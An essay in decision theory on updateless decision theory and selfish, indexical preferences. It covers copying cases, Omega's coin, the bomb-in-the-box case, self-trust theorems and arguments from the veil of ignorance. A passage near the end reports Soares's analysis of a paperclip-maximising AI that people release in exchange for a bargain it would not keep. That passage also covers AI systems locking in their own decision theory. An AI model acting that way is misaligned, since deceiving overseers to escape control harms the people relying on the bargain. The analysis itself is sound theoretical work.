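| Indexical preference | Refuses Omega; switches to the one unit | Pays Omega; switches to the one unit |

(The egoist at the bottom right pays Omega only if she counts her counterpart in the heads world as herself.)

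One could object that the choosing copy does learn something, since she learns that she is the one with the choice. If she ignored that too, she would still assign probability 1/2 to being each copy and would prefer the two units. But the altruist learns the same fact and doesn't change her mind, so the information can't produce the reversal without the selfish preference. And an egoist who ignores which copy she is always acts as an averaging altruist would.

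A selfish agent can even be worse off if it gives up conditioning and keeps its preference. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) illustrates this with a bet adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Ten people close their eyes while God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and if it lands tails, on all ten. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a bet on heads. Suppose the bet wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and a woman who cares only about her own money finds she is wearing a red jacket.

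- If she conditions on this, heads has a probability of 1/11, because she had a chance of 1/20 of getting a jacket on heads and 1/2 on tails. The bet is worth (1/11) × $2 − (10/11) × $1, or about −$0.73, so she refuses.
- If she leaves heads at 1/2, on the grounds that somebody wears a red jacket either way, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she accepts.

Before God handed out the jackets, a policy of accepting was worth (1/20) × $2 − (1/2) × $1 = −$0.40 to her, so she would have planned to refuse. She keeps to that plan if she conditions and breaks it if she doesn't. An altruist who adds up everyone's money can leave the probability of heads at 1/2 and still refuse, because she counts one winner on heads and ten losers on tails. Someone who wants the benefits of updatelessness therefore has to change her preference along with her probabilities.

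### The price of not binding oneself

In the copying case, the chooser can take a units for itself or give b units to the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist is equally likely to become either one, so she values a policy of taking at a/2 and a policy of giving at b/2. Once copied, the chooser takes. If b is larger than a, she loses (b − a)/2 in expectation because she can't bind the chooser. With the original numbers, that is half a unit. She should give up anything up to that amount to stop being an egoist before the copying starts.

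If b is smaller than a, she loses nothing. She also loses nothing if nobody ever copies her, which is why human egoists have been able to ignore the problem.

Armstrong gave a similar example in 2014 of an agent that uses causal decision theory and values all its own future versions but no other copies. If someone duplicates this agent, it wants the duplicates to cooperate, but they become rivals. In effect, Armstrong wrote, the agent wants its future self to have different selfish values from its own, so that its overall values survive. He listed three remedies: UDT, causal decision theory with commitments made in advance, or a selfish utility function that values all copies equally.

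He concluded from cases like this that many non-indexical utility functions are stable under self-modification, but most selfish and indexical ones are not. He gave examples but no proof. In one example, a selfish agent that discounts its future welfare is stable if the discount is exponential, meaning each year of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same percentage, and unstable otherwise.

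Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of years until it arrives, and has to choose between 10 units in ten years and 11 units in eleven. Today these are worth 10/11 (about 0.91) and 11/12 (about 0.92), so it prefers the 11 units. Ten years later they are worth 10 and 5.5, so it takes the 10 units. With an exponential discount of 5% a year, it would prefer the 11 units at both times.

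The argument doesn't apply to some indexical preferences. The version of Jack who places no value on his later selves will soon die, but he sees nothing wrong with that and has no reason to change. Armstrong called this the most ridiculous selfish utility function.

### What an agent needs in order to trust itself

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent has no motive to change itself. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later self, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves.

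Their simplest theorem is about the repaired version of UDT, which chooses a complete policy at once. It states that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification. There is an "effective policy" that produces the same outward behaviour without it.
2. Assume that utility depends only on effective behaviour, so that the world doesn't reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Demski and colleagues call this Policy Fairness.
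3. The two policies then have the same expected utility, so the self-modification gains the agent nothing.

The proof uses one prior and one utility function to evaluate both policies, whatever the agent observes. An indexical egoist doesn't have one utility function in this sense. Before the copying, "modify myself so that the chooser gives away the two units" and "give away the two units" are equally good by her standard, as Policy Fairness requires. But she can't rely on the second policy, because the copy who has to carry it out will judge it by a different standard. She therefore has a reason to modify herself even in a fair world.

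Another of their theorems, about Dai's original version of UDT, shows this more clearly. That version chooses one act at a time, so the earlier agent has to trust decisions it hasn't made yet. One assumption is that the agent knows its own decision procedure. It may not know which act it will choose on observing o, but it is certain that the act will have the highest expected utility by the same prior and utility function. An egoist can know just as well how her copies will decide, but she distrusts them because she knows that each will maximise its own pleasure.

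These results show that a fixed utility function is enough for self-trust when the other assumptions hold, but not that an agent needs one. An egoist whom nobody will ever copy may have nothing to gain from modifying herself. Demski and colleagues don't discuss selfish preferences, and they describe their theorems as preliminary sketches. One assumption is very demanding, since the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

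### The bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known argument over whether an agent should keep to a policy at its own expense comes from the debate on functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. It concerns a case MacAskill (2019) proposed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

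A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a version where she is wrong once in a trillion trillion times and you are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you. You will meet no more predictors, so you can't take Left for the sake of your reputation.

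| Policy on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | There is no bomb, and you pay nothing | There is a bomb, and you burn to death |
| Take Right | There is a bomb, and you pay $100 | There is no bomb, and you pay nothing |

Taking Left is the better policy under the prior unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, so FDT recommends Left even to someone who can see the bomb. MacAskill thought this violated a basic constraint on any decision theory, that you should take the better option when you know what each will give you. A defender of FDT answered that you would be like a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and then complains that the bet was irrational.

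*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* finds that much of the criticism of FDT centres on its supposedly implausible recommendations in cases like this one. But a commenter in the debate described a version of the argument that works against UDT without any confusion about prediction, provided the person choosing is indexically selfish.

What an updateless agent should do when she sees a bomb depends on what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, so a bomb can only mean that the predictor has made her one mistake. The agent's policy for seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so an updateless agent can take Right too. If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person.

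| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| I am the simulation | The simulation ends | The simulation ends |
| I am the real person | I burn to death | I lose $100 |

The simulation ends as soon as it has chosen, so its choice doesn't affect its own welfare. Right is therefore as good as Left if she is simulated (the first row) and far better if she is real (the second), so an indexically selfish person chooses Right however likely she thinks it is that she is simulated. She knows that a simulation that chooses Left saves the real person $100, but this doesn't change her choice, because if she is the simulation, the real person is somebody else.

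A reader replied that even this person would want to bind herself to take Left before she opened her eyes. The answer that seems intuitively correct might then just result from a missed opportunity to commit. The other commenter agreed that she would want to commit, but said she could still reply that she hadn't, and that taking Right was rational given her values. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that such values were wrong.

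### Adopting UDT after seeing the bomb

The reader then asked why this made UDT incompatible with selfishness. A person who has seen the bomb could adopt UDT from that moment, with a utility function that counts only the copies who failed to commit themselves and then saw a bomb. This function is defined over whole worlds, and the reader thought that a person following UDT would then choose Right.

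That is so if she also adopts the probabilities she has after seeing the bomb. If she goes back to the earlier prior, the answer depends on the value she gives to a world in which no real person sees a bomb, which is the constant C from the incubator case. A policy of taking Left makes such a world almost certain. If she values that world at zero, and her own future life is worth more than $100 to her, under UDT she takes Right. If she values it as much as an ordinary life, she takes Left and saves the $100.

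She was told that nothing was wrong with the proposal, but that anyone who adopted it would no longer be indexically selfish. She would be "selfish in a different, perhaps alien or counterintuitive way", and might reasonably want to think about it for much longer before changing. Until then, UDT would be incompatible with her values. She probably couldn't make the commitment binding anyway without technology for self-modification.

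A further comment proposed a general conversion. If u is a utility function over centered worlds, let u′ be the sum of u over every person whom the pointer could mark. In a world w:

u′(w, π) = Σ_i u(w, i, π)

This gives each of those people a caring weight of 1. In the bomb case, the simulation's welfare adds the same amount to u′ whatever the choice, so u′ varies only with the real person's welfare, and UDT takes Left. In the copying case, the choice under u′ is between one unit and two, so the agent gives away the two. In both cases, the agent makes the choice the egoist would have committed to beforehand. The comment suggested that in many simple worlds an indexically selfish agent would prefer to commit to UDT with u′.

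This works when the number of people is fixed. When it varies, a selfish agent should prefer an average. Suppose someone will copy you only if a coin lands tails, and everyone present afterwards can buy a coupon for £0.60 that pays £1 on tails. Before the toss, you expect to be one person either way, so a policy of buying is worth 0.5 × (−£0.60) + 0.5 × £0.40 = −£0.10 to you. With u′, the gain on tails counts twice, so the same policy is worth 0.5 × (−£0.60) + 0.5 × £0.80 = £0.10. An egoist who committed to u′ would therefore bind herself to a bet she expects to lose money on.

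According to the comment, a further complication arises in messier worlds, where an agent may be unable to write down a utility function that distinguishes two people who will decide differently. Maximizing the sum still requires her to make a sacrifice whenever the other person gains more than she loses, but she can no longer infer that the other person will do the same.

### Is it a disagreement about values?

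In a 2023 exchange about FDT, somebody proposed that cases like the bomb depend on preferences. People who take Left value all their copies equally, people who take Right care only about the one they find themselves to be, and the dispute over which is more rational is mostly verbal. Dai thought it was a fair point that indexical values explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive. But he didn't think the dispute was only verbal, because whatever terms we use, we still have to account for the fact that someone with indexical values who uses causal decision theory has an incentive to give up both as soon as she can modify herself.

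Another participant objected that FDT doesn't value anything, because values belong in the utility function. In a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, an FDT agent cooperates only to reduce its own time in prison. This is true of that game, where both twins gain from cooperating. But it doesn't apply to the bomb case, where the simulation gains nothing by choosing Left, and the person who proposed the comparison meant cases like that.

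In the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic argued that a self-interested agent that identifies with its algorithm should care about the algorithm and not about the person in the real world. A respondent replied that FDT, like every other decision rule, becomes "kind of incoherent" when combined with indexical selfishness, and added that they weren't selfish in that way. This reply concedes too much, because an egoist who conditions on her evidence can rank her options at any given moment without contradicting herself. She gets into difficulty only when she compares her rankings from different moments.

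### Owing nothing to an earlier self

An egoist could accept all these calculations and reply that nobody asked her to commit herself. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* develops a reply of this kind for people who update on who they are. The objection to them is that they will accept bets that are certain to lose money. One such set of bets involves Sleeping Beauty, who in this version wakes twice if the coin lands tails.

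| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Offered on Sunday, before the toss | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Offered each time she wakes | −$19.90 | +$5.10, twice |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

The Sunday bet is worth $0.15 to her, so she takes it. When she wakes, she gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she follows evidential decision theory, she also reasons that on tails she will make the same choice at both wakings, so she counts $10.20 in winnings for tails. The second bet is then worth about $0.17, so she takes it too.

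*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that such charges can succeed or fail depending on whether the agent is altruistic or selfish. A Beauty who cared only about her winnings from the present waking would value the second bet at (1/3) × (−$19.90) + (2/3) × $5.10, or about −$3.23, and turn it down. But the main defence doesn't rely on this. If Beauty can plan on Sunday, she sees that the two bets together lose money and commits herself not to take both. If she can't, she wakes to a single bet that she believes is favourable. The loss is certain only when both bets are considered together, as they would be on Sunday, and she is no longer in that position. Similarly, someone who can commit to a policy before meeting Omega should commit to paying, but someone "born into" the problem after the coin has landed needn't pay.

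The author finds support in the philosopher Brian Hedden's 2015 defense of "time-slice rationality". Everyone accepts that several people can each act rationally and together produce a result that is bad for all of them. Hedden thinks the same is true of one person at different times. Anyone who calls Beauty irrational because her Sunday and Monday choices fit together badly is assuming, without argument, that Hedden is wrong.

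In the copying case, this lets the chooser keep the one unit if the original never had a chance to bind her. It doesn't help the original, who is still an egoist and would gain from binding her copies. The author accepts this, and recommends that an agent in that position modify itself to be updateless from then on, using the probabilities it has at that time. An egoist who follows this advice keeps her existing partiality but prevents it from narrowing further.

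Dai replied that agents will often expect their future selves to act against their present preferences, but won't want to fix a specific policy because those future selves will know more. Such agents, Dai argued, should make themselves updateless and give up indexical values. At most moments in agents' lives, the agent would therefore have stopped updating long before, and Dai found it odd that the correct way to reason should be one that almost nobody uses. The author didn't find it odd, because most of those agents don't update only because a predecessor bound them, and no predecessor has bound him. He also didn't see why their number should affect what he values.

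Dai allowed that updating might be correct for people who have indexical values, and that we might happen to be among the few who do. That leaves open whether we ought to have them, and he wrote in 2024 that he was in essentially the same position as in 2011. Another commenter was wary of binding one's future self, because that self will know more and will describe the change as discovering who she should have been. Few people would want their ten-year-old selves to have had the power to prevent that.

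A commenter on Dai's original post had suggested that people might act selfishly because of an unexamined assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own, rather than because of a selfish preference. If so, correcting the mistake would remove the selfishness without sacrificing anything they value. The commenter doubted that neuroscience alone could decide between the two descriptions, since deciding what counts as a person's true values is partly a moral judgement.

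Another reason Dai mentioned for keeping an "irrational" decision theory is that we might value having one that isn't too alien. Someone who valued this would have a utility that depends on how she thinks as well as on what she does, so she wouldn't satisfy Policy Fairness, but she could still be stable. In the copying case, binding the chooser gains her half a unit of pleasure. If remaining the kind of egoist she is now matters more to her than that, she should leave herself as she is.

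## Choosing how far back the standpoint lies, and whether that makes values impersonal

An egoist who decides to bind her later selves must choose whether to bind them to the preferences she has now or to those she had before she knew so much about herself. *Where do selfish values come from?* presents this as a choice between freezing selfish values and rewinding them, and Dai pointed out that someone who rewinds hers to before her first observation is "no longer selfish". If rationality required the egoist to rewind that far, UDT would tell her how to pursue her goals and also rule some of them out.

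### Freezing and rewinding

Dai had in mind the agent whose concern narrows with each observation. Suppose 100 such agents wake up in a building with twenty wards of five beds. At first, each cares equally about all 100. When an agent reads her ward number, she stops caring about the 95 people in the other wards, and when she reads her bed number, she stops caring about everyone but herself. Later, one of them, Alice, can either keep 10 units of welfare for herself or give 1 unit to each of the 99 others.

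| When Alice fixed her values | Whom she cares about | Keep | Give | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading her bed number | Herself | 10 | 0 | Keep |
| After reading her ward number | The five people in her ward | 10 | 4 | Keep |
| Before reading anything | All 100 people | 10 | 99 | Give |

Moving the standpoint only part of the way back may not change what she does. If she cares equally about n people including herself, keeping is worth 10 and giving is worth n − 1, so she gives only if n is at least 12.

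Suppose Alice can modify herself after reading her ward number but before reading her bed number. Like any agent of this kind, she will freeze her values as they are. This is 89 units worse by the values she woke up with, but she no longer has those values. A calculation can favour rewinding only if it already uses the earlier values.

An AI of this kind would judge its decision theory by that same theory, but Dai thought humans judge themselves by something mysterious, which he called "normativity" or "philosophy". A human might therefore decide that letting observations change her values had been a mistake, and might want to correct it even if the correction was worse by her current values.

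One reason to call freezing values a mistake is that its timing is arbitrary. If Alice could have modified herself a minute earlier, before she read her ward number, she would have become someone who gives. It would be strange if what a person ought to value for the rest of her life depended on when the technology arrived. Freezing also preserves any narrowing that has already happened. If Alice had seen Omega's coin land tails before she froze her values, she would go on refusing to pay for that toss, although she would pay for later ones. Rewinding to before the first observation avoids both problems.

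But no human has ever had working beliefs and preferences at that moment. A newborn has no prior over possible worlds and no opinion about strangers, so a woman who tries to return to her values from that time is adopting ones she never had. We know the earliest values of Dai's agent only because he chose them, assuming "for concreteness" a version that begins by caring about everyone.

### The argument in full

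Dai wrote that he didn't know what to conclude from all this. His remarks nevertheless supply most of an argument that a rational agent should not be selfish:

1. If an agent's preferences change as it learns who it is, its later choices will sometimes frustrate its earlier preferences.
2. A rational agent prevents this by judging its policies with one set of preferences that no observation can change.
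3. The right set is the one that belongs to the standpoint before the agent's first observation.
4. At that standpoint nobody is "me", so these preferences can't give anyone extra weight for being oneself.
5. An agent that can't give anyone extra weight for being oneself should give everyone equal weight.
6. Therefore, a rational agent cares equally about everyone.

The copying case supports premise 1. People who think we are accountable at each moment only to our present selves will reject premise 2, and people who would rather keep their values fixed will reject premise 3. If we grant all three premises, premise 4 makes the agent's preferences impersonal, in the sense that one can state them without "I". This is a much weaker conclusion than equal concern for everyone, which depends on premise 5.

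### Equal chances and equal concern

One way to defend premise 5 doesn't require Alice to care about anyone else. Suppose she is selfish but thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 100 people. If we use her probability of being each person as that person's caring weight, every weight is 1/100, and the value of a policy is:

Σ_i (1/100) · u_i(w, π)

This is average welfare. Keeping is worth 10/100 = 0.1 to her, and giving is worth 99/100 = 0.99. She gives because she will probably turn out to be one of the people who receive something.

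The economist John Harsanyi used the same calculation in the 1950s to explain moral judgement. His impartial observer compares societies as if she had an equal chance of being each member, with that member's tastes and circumstances. If her preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, she prefers the society with the higher average utility. The philosopher John Rawls put his choosers behind a similar "veil of ignorance" but denied that they should rely on probabilities. He thought they should first compare the worst position in each society. In Alice's case somebody gets nothing either way, so her options tie under this rule. If we break the tie by comparing the next worst positions, giving is better.

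At the end of his 2014 discussion of Jack and Roger, Armstrong wrote that one would like to use Rawls's veil of ignorance and UDT-style commitments to argue for some kind of general altruism, but he left that argument for another time.

Such an argument would have to establish more than Harsanyi's does. Harsanyi described what someone would prefer if she were impartial. Alice can agree that giving is the morally better choice and still keep the 10 units without being irrational. To derive premise 6 from the veil, one would have to show that keeping them is irrational even when she knows she is Alice.

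It would also face Harsanyi's problem of how to compare one person's welfare with another's. If we measure Alice's welfare on a scale ten times finer than everyone else's, her 10 units become 100, and keeping beats giving by 100 to 99. Equal chances of being each person don't determine which scale to use, so a caring weight of 1 for everybody means little until someone has put all the u_i on a common scale.

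When the options contain different numbers of people, we also have to decide whether the person behind the veil is sure to exist. Suppose she can choose a world of 10 people with a welfare of 10 each or a world of 100 people with a welfare of 9 each. If she is equally likely to be anyone in whichever world she chooses, she ranks the worlds by average welfare and prefers the smaller one, by 10 to 9. If she is equally likely to be any of 100 possible people, and non-existence counts as zero, she ranks the worlds by total welfare and prefers the larger one, which is worth 9 to her, while the smaller is worth (10/100) × 10 = 1.

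In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one participant considered a standpoint of even greater ignorance. Dai had doubted that agents with theories like UDT care about one another. He thought such an agent would take over another if doing so had no bad consequences for itself. It might hold back because its decision was correlated with what others would do to it, but Dai saw that reasoning as very different from caring about them.

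The participant answered with a story about an agent that has just woken up and has not yet learned what it values. Its utility function is in a sealed envelope. The agent can open the envelope right away, or it can first commit to cooperating with every other agent that wakes up in this position and is clever enough to notice the choice. Cooperation among so many agents would probably raise total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility. An agent that had made the commitment would not later kill another agent in its sleep to steal five dollars.

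The commitment makes sense for the agent in the story, if it has some way to compare utility functions that it hasn't read. But an egoist who hears the story already knows her own utility function. To persuade her that she should act as if she didn't, we would already need premise 3.

### Trade between possible worlds

A comment thread under *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* discusses another way agents could come to share values, without having to forget who they are. Nesov had claimed that agents in different possible worlds can trade. Dai asked whether this meant that all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, in all possible worlds, should make one "global trade" and adopt a single compromise between their preferences.

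His argument starts with two agents in the same world who can read each other's source code. They should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each can see that the other will cooperate only if it does. Adopting a common set of preferences is a way to cooperate. Two agents in different possible worlds have the same reason to adopt common preferences if each has worked out that the other might have existed. If we repeat this for every pair, or include everyone at once, all agents end up with the same preferences. Dai noted that these preferences might not even have the form of a utility function whose expected value one maximises.

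Nesov illustrated the benefit of the trade with two worlds that branch from the same past and are equally likely to be actual. Agent A will exist in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce, say, 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values.

| What each agent does | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Serves its own goals | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
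| Serves the other's goals | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

A reader objected that A can't produce anything of value to B in a world where B doesn't exist. Nesov replied that people clearly care about worlds they are absent from, since nobody would accept a penny a day for life in exchange for the eternal torture of everyone else after her death. The reader accepted this because Nesov's example had stipulated that A could produce what B values.

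That stipulation fails for many selfish preferences. Nesov allowed that someone could have preferences specially designed to ignore worlds where she is absent, and a pure egoist's preferences are much like that. If B cares only about her own welfare, A has nothing to offer her in a world where she doesn't exist. The egoist can trade only with agents whose worlds contain her, or someone she counts as herself. Global trade therefore leaves out the people whose values the argument was supposed to change, unless they have something to gain in another world.

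Another reader thought the example was just a prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in different worlds, and asked what would make them cooperate. To cooperate, each agent has to be able to tell whether the other would keep its side of the bargain. Omega can do this in counterfactual mugging, but ordinary agents may not be able to.

Nesov also disagreed with Dai about how the trade would affect the traders. "Agents don't need to merge by changing anything in their individual preferences," he wrote. He saw merging as just a way of looking at a group. We can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as one agent and a merged pair, or as a single merged agent, and their actions are the same under each description. He required only that the overall plan be better for the agents than any plan a smaller group of them could make.

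Dai compared this to the "core" in cooperative game theory, which is the set of agreements that no group of players can improve on by leaving to make its own. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player who leaves the agreement to cooperate can't expect the other to keep cooperating, so she can count on only 0. The agreement is therefore in the core, although each player would rather defect alone and get 3.

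The wards example illustrates what Nesov meant. Suppose all 100 people are purely selfish, and the offer was equally likely to go to any of them. Each person's expected gain is 10/100 = 0.1 if everyone would keep the 10 units, and 99/100 = 0.99 if everyone would give. Each therefore has a selfish reason to be a person who gives, as long as the others will give only if she would. So Alice gives when she receives the offer, and nobody's preferences have changed.

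The numbers are the same as behind the veil, but Alice's motive is still selfish, and in other cases she will act differently. Suppose the offer was always going to come to Alice and the 99 others could never have done anything for her. Then she has nothing to gain from an agreement, and she keeps the 10 units. An agent with equal concern for everyone would give up the 10 units in both cases. Trade can make selfish people act impartially, but only where they have something to offer one another.

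The terms of trade needn't be equal either. Nesov thought that an agent's weight in the compromise would depend on how much control it has over the world and how probable it was that an agent with its preferences would exist. A reader worried that the vast number of other possible preferences would then outweigh human ones. Nesov answered that nobody has to care about possible preferences for their own sake, only about whether those who hold them will help in return. This makes the compromise more practical and less like morality, since someone who could never have helped anybody gets nothing from it.

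### A prior with favourites

A simpler problem with premise 5 is that an agent can care unequally about people without knowing who it is. Suppose it gives Alice a caring weight of a, fixed in advance, and everyone else a weight of 1.

- If Alice gets the offer, keeping is worth 10a and giving is worth 99, so the agent keeps when a is greater than 9.9.
- If someone else gets the offer, keeping is worth 10 and giving is worth a + 98, so the agent gives.

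With a weight of 20, the agent's policy is to keep the 10 units if it turns out to be Alice and to give otherwise. The preference behind this policy can be stated without "I", and the agent can have it before learning who it is. This preference satisfies premise 4 but not premise 5.

A defender of the argument can ask why an agent that has observed nothing would start with Alice as its favourite. Each of the 100 people would like to name herself as the favourite, but she can do so only by using her knowledge of who she is, which rewinding was meant to remove. If they all rewind to the same standpoint and find the same preferences there, at most one of them can be the favourite, in which case the other 99 would be devoted to her instead of themselves.

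This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep ordinary selfishness by building it into the prior, but it doesn't show that the prior has to be impartial. That requires a further ethical principle, perhaps that one shouldn't favour anyone without a reason. Someone who accepts this principle can conclude without UDT that Alice's welfare is no more important than Beth's.

Dai made a similar point in 2023, when someone pressed him on his doubt about where UDT's preferences come from. He answered that calling something a preference doesn't solve the problem unless one can say which preferences are right or show that none are. He worried that UDT had turned puzzles about who one is into ethical problems, which people have not been very good at solving.

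### Committing to care about copies

Kosoy argues for committing in advance to care about one's copies, and her argument doesn't depend on a principle of impartiality. If copies disagree about whose welfare matters, she expects rational agents to settle the disagreement by negotiating with themselves.

The agents in her infra-Bayesian physicalism value their copies because the theory identifies an agent with its program. An agent's hypotheses describe both the physical world and the results of computations, and its utility depends on which computations the world runs. If the world runs the agent's program in two places, the observations in both places count, and the agent has no basis for preferring one set to the other.

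Suppose the five people in Alice's ward are copies of her, and that she could have made a commitment before the copying. Kosoy's argument then implies that she should care about all five equally. She still keeps the 10 units in the example, because 10 outweighs 4. The argument gives her no reason to care about the other 95 people, because she never expected to become any of them. It therefore supports fixing one's values just before the copying, but not at the much earlier standpoint before the first observation.

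Kosoy also conceded that her theory has a more serious problem as a model of human values. It allows only monotonic utility functions, which means that running an additional computation never makes the outcome worse. Such an agent can't prefer a world with one happy copy of itself to a world with the same happy copy and another in agony. It also can't regard a life of agony as worse than not existing, so it can't set the constant C, the value of a world without itself, above the value of even the most terrible life.

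Most selfish people would not accept this. Kosoy considered changing the mathematics to allow other utility functions, but allowing arbitrary ones might make questions about copies matters of preference again, as they are in UDT. One could also accept the theory's conclusions, though she called them quite bizarre. Her agents show that a precise theory can contain something close to selfishness, with equal concern among copies built in, but the theory currently also includes a view of non-existence that few humans share.

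### What an updateless agent cares about

The argument assumes that an agent's policy reveals what it cares about. Tyrrell McAllister questioned this in 2010. A UDT agent that has seen tails pays Omega, and it is natural to say that it does so because it still cares about the world where the coin landed heads. McAllister described three ways to understand such an agent:

- It regards all possible worlds as equally real, and acts in all of them at once.
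- It believes that only one world is actual, but goes on caring about the others as mere possibilities.
- It cares only about the actual world, and all it wants there is to do the right thing.

He developed the last of these. On this reading, the agent has a fixed function for evaluating acts, and "right" means "maximises this function". The function contains probabilities for worlds that the agent knows are not actual, but these are just part of a rule and no longer represent its beliefs. The agent is like a deontologist, who thinks that certain acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences.

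Oddly, this means that the agent can't give up utility if Omega asks for that instead of money. Whatever the agent does is the act that its function ranks highest, and doing that act is all it wants. In the ordinary version, it loses the $100, but from its own point of view it has lost nothing.

McAllister meant this as a way to imagine being a UDT agent, not as a claim about what goes on inside one. After Nesov criticised an earlier version, he also limited it to agents whose utility is a sum over separate worlds. But it's useful against the inference from premise 4 to a change in what an agent feels. An updateless Alice who gives to the 99 others may love them all equally, or she may feel nothing for them and follow the same policy because she thinks she ought to.

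The reading doesn't preserve her selfishness, however. A deontologist can use the word "I" because she wants her own act to be right. But the function that determines which act is right still has to assign weights to people before she knows which of them she is. If it gives everyone the same weight, she has to give away the 10 units, whatever her motive.

### Impersonal without being kind

An agent can also have impersonal values without caring about persons. An agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips accepts everything up to premise 4 without having to change its goal, because that goal does not refer to the agent.

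Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses the same example to argue against the belief that theories like UDT make agents friendly to one another. He starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An updateless agent leaves the second box, even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. If somebody fills both boxes regardless of what they expect the agent to do, the same agent takes both, because it has no preference for leaving money behind. In the same way, it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only when this gets it more of what it wants, so it defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

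Nesov suggested in 2009 that an AI that wanted only paperclips might leave humanity a share of the universe as its side of a trade with another possible world, in which humans had built an AI that shared their values. Soares examined a more direct bargain, in which people agree to release the paperclip maximiser in return for half the universe. Suppose they can't really understand how it will decide, but guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain, and they release it because a quarter of the universe in expectation seems better than the alternatives. Then they would have released it whether or not it was going to keep the bargain, so it would gain nothing by giving up half its paperclips.

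His objection allows that such agents sometimes make sacrifices. He describes a population in which 10% of opponents are rocks that always cooperate, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with each other and with the rocks. In this population, an updateless agent cooperates with a rock because its policy towards rocks affects how the other 90% treat it. If the agent's prior had contained only rocks, it would have defected, so an agent's apparent kindness can depend on whom it expected to meet.

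Soares's argument is strong against the idea that trade leads to benevolence. It doesn't apply to an agent that already cares equally about everyone, since that agent would want to help people who have nothing to offer. But the agent's equal concern for everyone doesn't come from UDT.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai later wrote that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, although he still thought it better than any other specific approach he knew. He said that if his future self followed something like UDT, it would be because that self judged it right by his best understanding of philosophy, not because an earlier self had committed him to it. He was even more opposed to building UDT into AIs that would keep using it until they decided to stop, which they would never do if UDT is reflectively consistent.

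This is a reason to be cautious about both freezing and rewinding. An agent that returns to the wrong starting values will be as stable as one that returns to the right ones, and will have no motive to look for the error.

The other person in the exchange cared only about the real world and rejected UDT without being an egoist. He asked whether by "indexical values" Dai meant caring specially about oneself or about the world that turns out to be actual. Their example was a driver who will take you out of the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him from a cash machine in town. Before the journey, you want him to predict that you will pay. Once you are at the machine, you would be better off keeping the money, even if you plan to give it all to charity.

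Dai agreed that an altruist who cares only about the actual world could reject UDT, but he didn't find this a compelling way to be altruistic. If only one world is real, he argued, your later self knows more about it than you do, so it's puzzling that you would want to overrule that self. The conflict would make sense if you cared about fewer worlds as you learned more, but then your altruism would change with your evidence. His correspondent didn't find the conflict puzzling, because the later self knows more and therefore has different incentives.

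The distinction matters because going back to before the first observation means giving up both information about which world is actual and information about who one is. Someone can give up either without the other. For example, the egoist who pays Omega but still takes the one unit for herself after the copying gives up the first but keeps the second.

Counterfactual mugging, the best-known argument for being updateless, concerns only which world is actual. An agent can fully accept that argument and remain selfish about a named person. The agent stops being selfish only when it also gives up the information about who it is. The argument for giving up that information comes from cases where agents are copied, and it covers only the people one might become.

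Dai raised a different problem, this time for preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences, in a 2025 comment on KatjaGrace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Theories like UDT already tell an agent to take some other agents' preferences into account when their decisions are linked with its own. If the agent's values also include those preferences, it seems to count them twice.

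He thought the same happens, to a lesser degree, if a utilitarian who values everyone's pleasure meets an egoist. Let u be the utilitarian's pleasure and e the egoist's. The utilitarian wants to maximise u + e, and the egoist wants to maximise e. If they compromise by giving both goals equal weight, they maximise:

(u + e) + e = u + 2e

The egoist's pleasure now counts double. The utilitarian should give up 10 units of her own pleasure whenever this gives the egoist more than 5. If both had been egoists, the compromise would have been u + e, which treats them equally. So a person who has rewound her values to equal concern and then trades with people who haven't counts half as much as they do.

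One could avoid this by remaining an egoist and relying on decision theory for all cooperation. Dai mentioned that option but noted that selfish values have problems of their own. He described his position as "high confusion and uncertainty".
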